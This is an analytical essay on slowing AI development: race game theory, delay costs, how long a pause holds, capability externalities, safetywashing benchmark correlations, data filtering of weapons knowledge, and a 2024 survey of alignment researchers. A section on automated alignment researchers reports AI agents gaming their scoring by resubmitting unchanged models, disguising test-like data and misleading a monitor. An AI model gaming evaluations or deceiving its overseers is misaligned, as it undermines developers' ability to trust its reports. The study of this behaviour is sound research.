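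Whether that is worth it depends on how much you would dislike a world led by the rival. The table gives your expected score for two invented values of the rival's world, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a world led by your country is 1. The scores assume that if neither country rushes, the resulting world is worth the average of the two countries' worlds, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

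| | Rival's world is worth 0.4 | Rival's world is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Only you rush | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Only the rival rushes | 0.16 | 0 |

If the rival's world is worth 0.4, holding back when the rival also holds back gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which beats the 0.50 from rushing, and the countries are in a stag hunt. If living under the rival is as bad as extinction, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when the rival's world is worth about 0.11. So, on Carlsmith's risk figures, a government should break a truce that the rival is keeping only if it thinks the rival's victory would be nearly as bad as human extinction.

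Governments may not believe those figures. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who thinks the risk is 1% will race whatever anyone else does and see no point in an agreement. But he argues that people shouldn't assume the worst version of the game. If each country announces that the other is bound to cheat, both will race, even if both would have kept an agreement. Grace similarly argued that if America would regulate AI were it not for China pushing ahead, China could get a mutual slowdown by proposing one.

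Matching a rival's speed isn't always best, even when the rival is certain to race. Grace built a model in which unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a careful player can choose to work only on safety, which gives up any chance of winning but passes half the benefit of the work to the rival. On her other assumptions, the careful player should still put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. She made only modest claims for the model. Its result depends on the rival using the research, which a rival in a hurry might not do.

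### How long a delay is worth

Even a perfectly enforced slowdown would delay the benefits of safe superintelligence. If such a system could cure diseases and help prevent wars, people will die during the delay whom it might have saved. Carlsmith's test is whether each extra year of delay lowers the risk from misaligned AI by more than the risk people face from other causes that year.

Carlsmith weighs delay against two background risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. For catastrophes other than AI that could end civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic, he assumes a risk of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Assuming safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, which favours the case for hurrying, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts misalignment risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on which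 background risk matters more to you. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

For instance, suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the first year of extra research lowers the risk by 2 points, the second by 1 point, the third by half a point, and so on. Launching now has an 80% chance of success. Waiting a year raises that to 82%, but with a background death rate of 0.75% a year, only 99.25% of people would be alive to benefit, which gives 0.9925 × 0.82 = 81.4%. Repeating the calculation for longer delays gives the best time to launch at each background rate.

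| Yearly background risk | What it represents | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Other existential catastrophes | 5 years |
| 0.75% | Deaths at today's rate | 2 years |
| 2.5% | Deaths at Bostrom's rate | None |

The last row comes from the most prominent argument for a short delay. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never launching, launching now raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone. That holds for any *x* below about 97%.

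Bostrom doesn't present a 97% risk as acceptable. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said that counting only existing people might be one part of a more plausible view, but that he wouldn't argue it is the correct stance. When he lets the launch date vary, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and so does very slow progress, because waiting achieves little.

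His assumption about when safety research works best also leads him to recommend, in many of his scenarios, that developers move quickly to AGI and then pause before deploying it, or as he puts it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, because researchers could finally study the real system, followed by perhaps a year of fairly fast progress and then a slowdown. This fits Belrose's view that researchers need capable systems to learn from. But someone has to keep the finished AGI contained during the pause, while rivals catch up and investors wait. If the system is dangerous to its own developers, it may cause harm before it is deployed.

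Carlsmith disputes Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5%, which Bostrom gets by dividing 1 by the 40 years an average person has left. By Bostrom's own figures, though, 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year or about 0.8% of the world's population. The two rates differ because most people are fairly young and their risk of dying rises with age. The lower rate is better for a delay of a few years because it reflects how many people would die in that time.

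Carlsmith also calls leaving out future people a "morally glaring omission," and the 0.1% rate matters more once they are counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis that considered humanity as a whole, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. A company whose leaders hope to live for centuries may therefore want to launch sooner than is good for humanity.

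None of this supports waiting for certainty. If misalignment risk were down to 1% and falling by only 0.05 points a year, another year's delay would add more risk than it removed, even at the 0.1% background rate. Carlsmith uses reasoning like this against advocates who want a formal proof of safety, or near-complete consensus, before development resumes. The background risk might also rise during a pause, for example if existing AI models make biological weapons easier to build, which would make a long delay more dangerous.

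### How long a pause could hold

In practice, governments would have to keep everyone else from catching up, which is hard because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. Carlsmith uses this estimate to work out how long a pause would hold if someone cheated.

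If the leading developers stop, a secret project with 10% of their compute needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to match them. If the compute required halves every eight months, that takes about 27 months, or 3.32 halvings (2<sup>3.32</sup> ≈ 10). A project with 1% of the compute needs twice as many halvings and catches up in about four and a half years.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the halving time was between 5 and 14 months. In a newer and more informal estimate from January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. That means a halving every 6 months, though his figure may include some gains from better hardware.

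| Halving time | Time to catch up with 10% of the compute | Time to catch up with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months (slow end of the 2024 range) | 47 months | 93 months |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6 months (Amodei's guess) | 20 months | 40 months |
| 5 months (fast end of the 2024 range) | 17 months | 33 months |

The same arithmetic applies to any fixed legal limit on training compute. At the central estimate, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations two years from now could match one that takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> today. To hold capability constant, a treaty would have to cut its limit to an eighth every two years. Carlsmith suggests that treaty drafters plan for this from the beginning.

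These figures assume that research continues at its old pace. A pause would probably slow it, since developers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, and the secret project couldn't run many. But AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and potentially a fair amount longer. He is much more doubtful that it could do so for decades.

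Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so inspectors can find them, but research on better algorithms is harder to detect because a small team can do it in an ordinary office. Carlsmith compares a ban on such research to the treaty against biological weapons, which had no effective inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly broke for years. To be highly confident that nobody was doing forbidden research, governments would need surveillance that he finds frightening in its own right.

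A company can also slow down on its own. If it is six months ahead of its rivals, it can spend those months on safety and still be level with them at the end, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Or it can drop out of the race and publish its safety research for the others to use. Neither choice stops the other companies, so the time gained is short.

### Permission to resume, and who would hold power

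A temporary pause needs someone to decide when it is safe to continue. Within one country, that could be the neutral certifier Carlsmith wants. It would examine each company's evidence confidentially while the others kept competing. It wouldn't have to build AI itself, just as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them.

Two rival countries have no neutral regulator that both would trust. If the United States wants to train a stronger model, it may have to show an international body exactly how the model works. It would fear that some of the body's staff report to Beijing, and China would have the same fear about Washington. Secret projects could use any leaked methods and would then catch up sooner than the table suggests. The countries could share all their methods openly, but then the leader would have to give away its advantage. They could also agree to stop with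 no procedure for starting again, which is simpler but makes no use of whatever the safety researchers learn. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted checking might help but admits that he doesn't have a solution.

These difficulties create pressure to put all advanced AI development into one international project, or to let the strongest country enforce the rules on the rest. This is one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint, because whoever controlled the only advanced AI could become extremely hard to remove. He is most concerned about plans that rely on one country or alliance, even a democratic one, gaining military dominance through AI.

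Such plans could also provoke the war they were supposed to make unnecessary. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what happens if other countries expect the United States to gain overwhelming power from AI. Fearing for their survival, they might attack first. The United States could promise not to threaten them, but the promise is hard to believe, because power on that scale would be tempting and later leaders might want different things. (By "restraint" Patell and Guest mean keeping this promise. They don't mean slowing AI down.)

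A slowdown could also help authoritarian states. Democracies might regulate their own companies while authoritarian states carried on, or lose their lead during an international pause. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. A permanent dictatorship would be terrible even if nobody lost control of an AI, and the fact that extinction is worse doesn't justify dismissing that risk. But racing carries the same risk, because whoever wins an unrestrained race may gain enormous power. A slower pace would give people more time to build checks on that power.

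### Whether restraint should replace alignment research

After weighing all this, Carlsmith supports serious work towards restraint, including ambitious international agreements. He rejects the further step, which he associates with Yudkowsky and Soares, of having people concerned about AI safety stop trying to align AI systems and work almost entirely on a ban. (He notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported research into the internal workings of models, so the disagreement may be narrower than it looks.)

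His reasons depend on how long he expects a pause to last. Making people smarter through biology would probably take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods and produce the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research. Copying human brains into computers might eventually be faster, but he thinks the technology is still far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. If a pause holds for only a few years, he thinks the time is better spent making AI systems that can safely do alignment research themselves.

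That requires access to capable models and plenty of compute, so Carlsmith prefers rules that apply at each new level of capability to a single long stop in which everything else waits. The rules would set a standard that developers can meet, and regulators would decide each time whether further delay is justified. If illegal projects were catching up, for example, regulators might have to accept a lower standard.

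Carlsmith grants that MIRI's priorities would make more sense to someone who was highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades could save humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think today's researchers are intelligent enough to solve alignment, so they see little value in giving those researchers a few more years. Carlsmith thinks the researchers' work could make the difference in many realistic situations, with or without a pause.

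## Experiments on limiting capability and separating it from safety

Carlsmith's advice to continue alignment research assumes that the research does more for safety than for capability. Some alignment researchers doubt this. A method that makes a model easier to direct also tends to make it more useful, which brings in customers and money for the next model. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality. Since 2021, experimenters have measured how closely safety and capability are related, and tested whether a developer can remove one ability from a model without affecting the rest.

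### The dispute over capability externalities

MIRI acted on the worry early. Its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a blogger who thinks this was a mistake quotes a later explanation from someone involved. Yudkowsky and Soares supposedly had a way of thinking that helped with both capabilities and alignment, and it might spread to OpenAI if staff talked to other alignment researchers. The person quoted had come to believe that there was too little evidence for this and that they should have shared more.

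In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed that safety researchers choose projects that improve safety relative to general capability, and avoid those that mainly make models more capable overall. Under this rule, teaching a model to resist malicious instructions would probably qualify, but teaching it to answer more questions correctly would not, even though wrong answers can do harm.

Christiano has defended his own work against this kind of criticism. From 2017 to 2020 he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used the method for ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that the simplest plausible ways to align a model involve training it on people's judgements of what it does, so researchers needed to find out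 how well that works. He thought the effect on capabilities was small, because simpler methods did nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF before long anyway. He didn't claim that every improvement to RLHF helps alignment.

Commenters argued about how much RLHF had increased AI investment through ChatGPT. One thought it wasn't crazy to credit ChatGPT with $10 billion of investment. A guess in the same discussion put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so ChatGPT's share would be 2% to 5%. RLHF would account for only part of that share, since ChatGPT also had a much stronger underlying model than earlier chatbots.

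Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to the distinction between safety and capabilities research. He finds it useful when one person is choosing a project, but too unclear to organise a whole field around, because safety researchers disagree about which work belongs in each category. He argued that they would never get anything done if they had to prove that their work had no effect on capabilities, just as renewable energy researchers wouldn't if they had to prove that their experiments emitted no carbon. A reader replied that developing capabilities too early might be fatal, whereas solving alignment early would do no harm. Ngo agreed that advancing capabilities without an outsized benefit for alignment is needlessly risky. He disputed only that anyone knows whether alignment or capabilities is the harder problem.

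The blogger opposes withholding research because, in their view, anyone who learns how to build an aligned general intelligence will also learn a lot about building a general intelligence. A researcher who avoids every topic with implications for capabilities may therefore avoid the most promising ones. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that if AI companies are bound to discover an idea on their way to AGI, a safety researcher can keep quiet about it until they do, and then build on it openly. This seems sensible, but the researcher has to guess what other people will discover, and the commenter admitted to never knowing whether these decisions were right.

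### Measuring the overlap

Hendrycks and Mazeika later joined a team that tried to replace such arguments with measurements. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that do better on safety tests are safer or just more capable. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

The researchers first gave each model a single score for general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects, and rescaled them so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted total of these results on which the models differed most, and used that total as the capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, which means that a model that did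 well on one test usually did well on the others.

For each safety test, Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by capability and by safety, and compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, a standard measure of how well rankings agree. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety. Two of the models differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and exactly opposite rankings −100%.

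For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. The table gives some of their results, with all tests scored so that a higher score means a safer model.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
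|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
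| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the tests examined mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its score on any of these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

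The stronger models knew more about ethics, but they didn't behave better in the text games, and they flattered users more. This fits the distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do. Ren and colleagues noticed the same pattern but warned against relying on it, because another test of behaviour might correlate with capability.

How strongly a safety measure correlates with capability can depend as much on the formula as on the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Calibration had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy when measured by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but a 95.5% correlation when measured by the Brier score, another common formula. The difference arises because the Brier score also penalizes uncertainty. A model that always claims 70% confidence and is right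 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always claims 95% and is right 95% of the time. But the uncertainty penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first model and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a safety test good, since a test that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. A high correlation suggests that the property being tested will improve as models do, though the property may still be important. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't improve in this way.

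The figures also compare finished models, while the dispute about externalities concerns research methods. A method that makes a model admit ignorance instead of repeating a myth could raise its TruthfulQA score without changing its mathematics or medicine scores, even though the two kinds of score rise together across the industry. To find out whether a method has a capability externality, researchers have to test a model before and after applying it.

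Ren and colleagues also called alignment theory a counterproductive guide to safety research. Their data don't support such a broad claim, because their two alignment tests measure whether people or AI judges like a chatbot's answers, which has little to do with whether a very capable system would deceive its developers. They say themselves that if such problems persist in stronger models, current alignment tests fail to capture them, which is a good reason to build better tests.

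### What safety training costs a model

Experimenters can measure the alignment tax more directly, by comparing one model before and after safety training. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters by putting examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations before the user's question. Small models became somewhat worse at other tasks, while large ones lost little or nothing.

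In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3. The resulting models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage. That stage used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

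The alignment tax was therefore small in this case, and a company that considered customers as well as test scores would have seen a net gain. This supports the view that safety work can compete, but it is also the effect that concerned Christiano's critics. RLHF taught the model few new facts, but it turned a tool for specialists into something the public would use.

In more recent experiments, whether safety training reduces capability has depended on the method. Tiansheng Huang and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training made models built for step-by-step reasoning safer but worse at reasoning, and called the loss a "safety tax". Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models with little or no such loss. They disqualified any method that significantly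 lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, and found a method that passed for all ten.

A method that passes this check may still reduce capabilities. Chen and colleagues failed a model only if its whole margin of error lay below the original model's result, so the check could miss small losses, and they tested only those three areas. Methods that passed were also not easy to think of. Human safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten problems, and for three of those seven, no human idea both passed the check and improved the model on every safety test.

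### Removing one ability

Bostrom doubted that engineers could limit an AI by withholding data, because an intelligent enough AI might work out what was missing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried withholding data from language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They removed documents about biological weapons from the training data and trained new models from scratch on the rest, aiming for a model that knew little about the subject but was otherwise normal.

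A simple program first flagged documents that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, and cleared the rest, which made up more than 90% of the total. In the strict version of the filter, the team deleted every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage, so the team deleted only about 5% of that stage. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

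To measure the loss, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology part of WMDP, the weapons-knowledge test in the table above. Its questions cover fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. But the team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. (Their discovery also weakens the −87.5% in the table, since some of the "knowledge" of stronger models may have been skill at taking tests.)

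The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but above models that had received circuit breaking. Circuit breaking retrains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading and 53 school and professional subjects outside biology.

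The filtering also held up when the team tried to teach the models the missing subject afterwards. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards. A determined group could still retrain the models further, and O'Brien and colleagues expect its main difficulty to be finding good material and experts. Durability matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

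The filtered models lacked certain facts but could easily use them when the team supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence or combination of defences withstood every attack the testers tried. A company that keeps its model on its own computers could even benefit from the model's ability to use supplied information, by letting it consult a library of sensitive biology only for trusted users.

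O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject, hoping to confuse the filtered models further. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology taught the models to guess better.

In a similar experiment reported in 2025, Anthropic researchers filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell a third of the way to random guessing, which on a test with four options would take a model from 34% to 31%. They reported that the models kept their useful abilities. The effect looks much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, though the tests and filters differed.

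Filtering has worked less well at preventing bad behaviour. Other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees them won't have it. But a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and some familiarity with bad behaviour may help it learn what to refuse.

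Bostrom's doubt is still unresolved for stronger systems. O'Brien and colleagues' model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and they stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the standard test. A much more capable model might work out the missing information from the ordinary biology that the filter let through. Anyone using filtering to argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe would have to test that model rather than rely on results from a smaller one.

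### AI systems as alignment researchers

If capable models can do alignment research, their capability also affects safety. Anthropic and its research fellows tested whether models can do this work several times in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that retrained other models to flatter users less and to resist some attempts to trick them. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether AI could help alignment keep pace with capability, and reported on agents that looked for ways to supervise a strong model with a weaker one. In August, Chen and colleagues published a broader study.

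The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. For each of ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code for approval to a monitor, which was another copy of Claude. It then trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results, but they weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

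The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed. A method that raises a model's result on a test from 40% to 85% closes (85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 75% of the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

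The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods reduced nearly every kind of misbehaviour in Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations. When the agents had only one test to optimise for, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

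The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that the humans attempted, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The 28 human researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. But they submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods, some of which would score well by luck, and keep the best. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better.

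*Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method for deception closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. It also reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

A better argument for the agents' usefulness is that they didn't seem to need human direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. But people still chose the problems and built the tests, and the agents had read the human literature. On the flattery problem, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one published technique.

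In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents were optimizing directly for the audit that produced these figures, so the similar results apply only to its ten problems. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

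The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others disguised training data that imitated the tests, or misled the reviewer about a forbidden plan. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The monitors also used the same model as the agents and may have had the same blind spots.

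All ten problems had good tests before the work began. The study's bolder title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, leaves out the important condition that the failures be "well-characterized". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check. AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors without intending to deceive, and both humans and other AI systems could miss them. Developers would then be confident that the next model was aligned when it wasn't.

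The experiment is also relevant to the worry that led MIRI to keep its research private. The agents' loop of proposing, training and scoring isn't specific to safety. Anthropic has published the code, so someone could replace the safety tests with mathematics tests, and the same programs would look for ways to make models better at mathematics. Companies probably have similar tools already, so the externality may be small, but it isn't obvious whether a project like this satisfies Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule.

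### One ability or all of them

Filtering training data works fairly well for limiting abilities that depend on particular facts, as some weapons research does. It is much less promising for hacking, persuasion or long-term planning. Hacking depends on programming skill, which models learn from a large part of the training data. Programming is also one of the main things customers pay for, so a developer who removed it would lose much of the product. An AI would need these broader abilities to escape human control, which is the danger that worries most alignment researchers. Filtering therefore does more against misuse by people than against that danger, and a developer can filter only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

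A cap on general capability would also cover the unforeseen dangers. The results in *Safetywashing* suggest that limiting compute would be a blunt but effective way to impose this cap, at least while methods stay the same. Ren and colleagues found a 96.5% rank correlation between training compute and capability in models without chat training. Chat models trained with more compute scored higher on weapons-related biology, but they were also better at avoiding common misconceptions, so a cap would hold back some safety properties along with the dangerous knowledge. The correlations don't show how much safety is worth giving up to limit that knowledge.

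Opponents of a cap can cite the August experiment as evidence that capable models speed up alignment research. But a cap at today's level would leave Opus 4.8 available, and the agents could keep working while nobody trained anything stronger. This might be valuable if, as Chen and colleagues worry, alignment improves more slowly than capability once experiments take longer. In their view, the harder failures may show up only when a model works by itself for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour.

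The case against capping AI capabilities depends partly on whether the next generation of models could solve alignment problems that current models can't, or would mainly produce more research than anyone can check. To test this, experimenters would have to give some alignment researchers a stronger AI assistant and others a weaker one, set both groups a problem that has no benchmark, and find some other way to tell which group was right.

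## The 2024 survey of alignment researchers

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Most supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Most also rejected the idea that alignment researchers should avoid work that might make AI more capable, and AE Studio thought this combination needed explaining.

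### How the survey worked

The company published two accounts of the results. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, cover the alignment researchers alone. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* adds a parallel survey of about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. AE Studio found nearly all the respondents by posting on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. (For the alignment survey, Berg and colleagues mention only LessWrong.)

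In its recruitment post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, AE Studio estimated that the form would take 10 to 15 minutes. For each alignment researcher who completed it, the company would give $40 to an AI safety organisation of that person's choice. A reader asked whether someone who had only taken an introductory course counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that the form would record such details and that the company would encourage "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part, so respondents largely decided for themselves whether they qualified.

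The donation had a stricter condition, since it was only for researchers with current grant funding. AE Studio made 93 donations, totaling $3,720, and offered none for forms received after 9 March. The other 30 or so respondents presumably had no grant or answered too late.

After answering questions about their background, personality and moral values, respondents rated statements about alignment on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then rated the same statements again, this time predicting what the alignment community as a whole believes. This let Berg and colleagues compare respondents' own views with the views they attributed to the community.

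### Why someone could give both answers

Over 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Elsewhere in their report, Berg and colleagues put the share at roughly two-thirds. According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a later post by the survey's organisers, about 70% disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65% disagreed that "advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals".

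The pause statement is about how fast the whole industry should move, while the other two are about what alignment researchers may do in the meantime. Similarly, a marine biologist can support a deep cut in the national fishing quota and still catch fish for her own research, because her catch hardly affects the stock and she may learn something that helps protect it.

Suppose an alignment researcher thinks her project has a 10% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by a week. The expected loss of time is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 days, or about 17 hours. She also thinks an international slowdown would delay dangerous AI by two years. She can campaign for the slowdown and continue her project without contradicting herself, as long as she expects the project to do more for safety than 17 extra hours would.

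The statement about research that "should not be done" is also very strict. Read literally, it would forbid a project with a one-in-a-million chance of advancing capabilities. Even someone who follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule could reject the statement, because their rule allows some gain in capability. The 70% who disagreed may therefore include both people who worry a good deal about capability externalities and people who think the worry is mistaken.

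"Mutually exclusive goals" is harder to interpret. It could mean that one person can't pursue both goals, that success at one rules out success at the other, or that society has to choose between them. RLHF is a counterexample to the second reading, since it made models both easier to direct and more useful. AE Studio acknowledges that two respondents found the questions about capabilities and alignment unclear, and others may have been unsure without mentioning it.

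Respondents also rated how promising they found different kinds of alignment research. They rated evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) and interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) highest, getting AI to solve alignment lower, and theory lowest. Evaluations and interpretability both need models to study, so supporters of a pause had a practical reason to want alignment research exempted, though Berg and colleagues don't report whether any of them wanted this.

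The pause statement covers only one of the five kinds of limit, slowing or pausing frontier AI development, and Berg and colleagues report no results on the other four. Respondents also didn't have to choose between a pause and more alignment research, so the survey can't show that they would rather limit AI than align it, and many probably wanted both.

### How many people held both views

Neither write-up gives the number of respondents who both supported a pause or slowdown and rejected the strict rule about research, but the published percentages limit the possible range. At least 60% supported a pause or slowdown and about 70% rejected the rule. Those shares add up to at least about 130%, so at least about 30% of respondents must have done both. At most, everyone who supported a pause or slowdown also rejected the rule.

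| Answers combined | Lowest possible share, if 60% supported a pause or slowdown | Lowest possible share, if two-thirds did |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause or slowdown, and rejects the rule against research that might advance capabilities | 30% | 37% |
| Supports a pause or slowdown, and rejects "mutually exclusive goals" | 25% | 32% |
| All three | 0% | 2% |

Cameron Berg gave the exact sample size as 124 in a later comment, so 30% is about 37 people. Because the published figures are rounded, the real minimum could be a few points higher or lower. But it is well above zero for either pair of answers, so the combination can't come only from one group that wants a pause and a separate group that is relaxed about capabilities.

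An exact count would be more informative than these limits. If the two views were unrelated, about 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of respondents would hold both. A figure close to 30% would mean that supporters of a pause were more worried than others about advancing capabilities through their own research, while one above 42% would mean they were less worried. The project's public code repository, *alignment survey dashboard*, includes the anonymised responses, so anyone can do the count.

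### The organisers' explanation

Berg and colleagues interpret the results to mean that alignment researchers think capabilities research is moving too quickly for their own work to speed it up much further. On this reading, the researchers support slowing the industry because it is moving too fast, and they see little harm in adding slightly to its speed for the same reason.

This is plausible, but the survey didn't measure it, since respondents never had to estimate how much alignment research contributes to capabilities. They could have rejected the strict rule for other reasons. Some may think alignment research speeds up capabilities considerably but that the gain in safety is worth it. Others may agree with Ngo that nobody can sort research reliably into the two categories. Researchers at AI companies might not want to condemn their own jobs.

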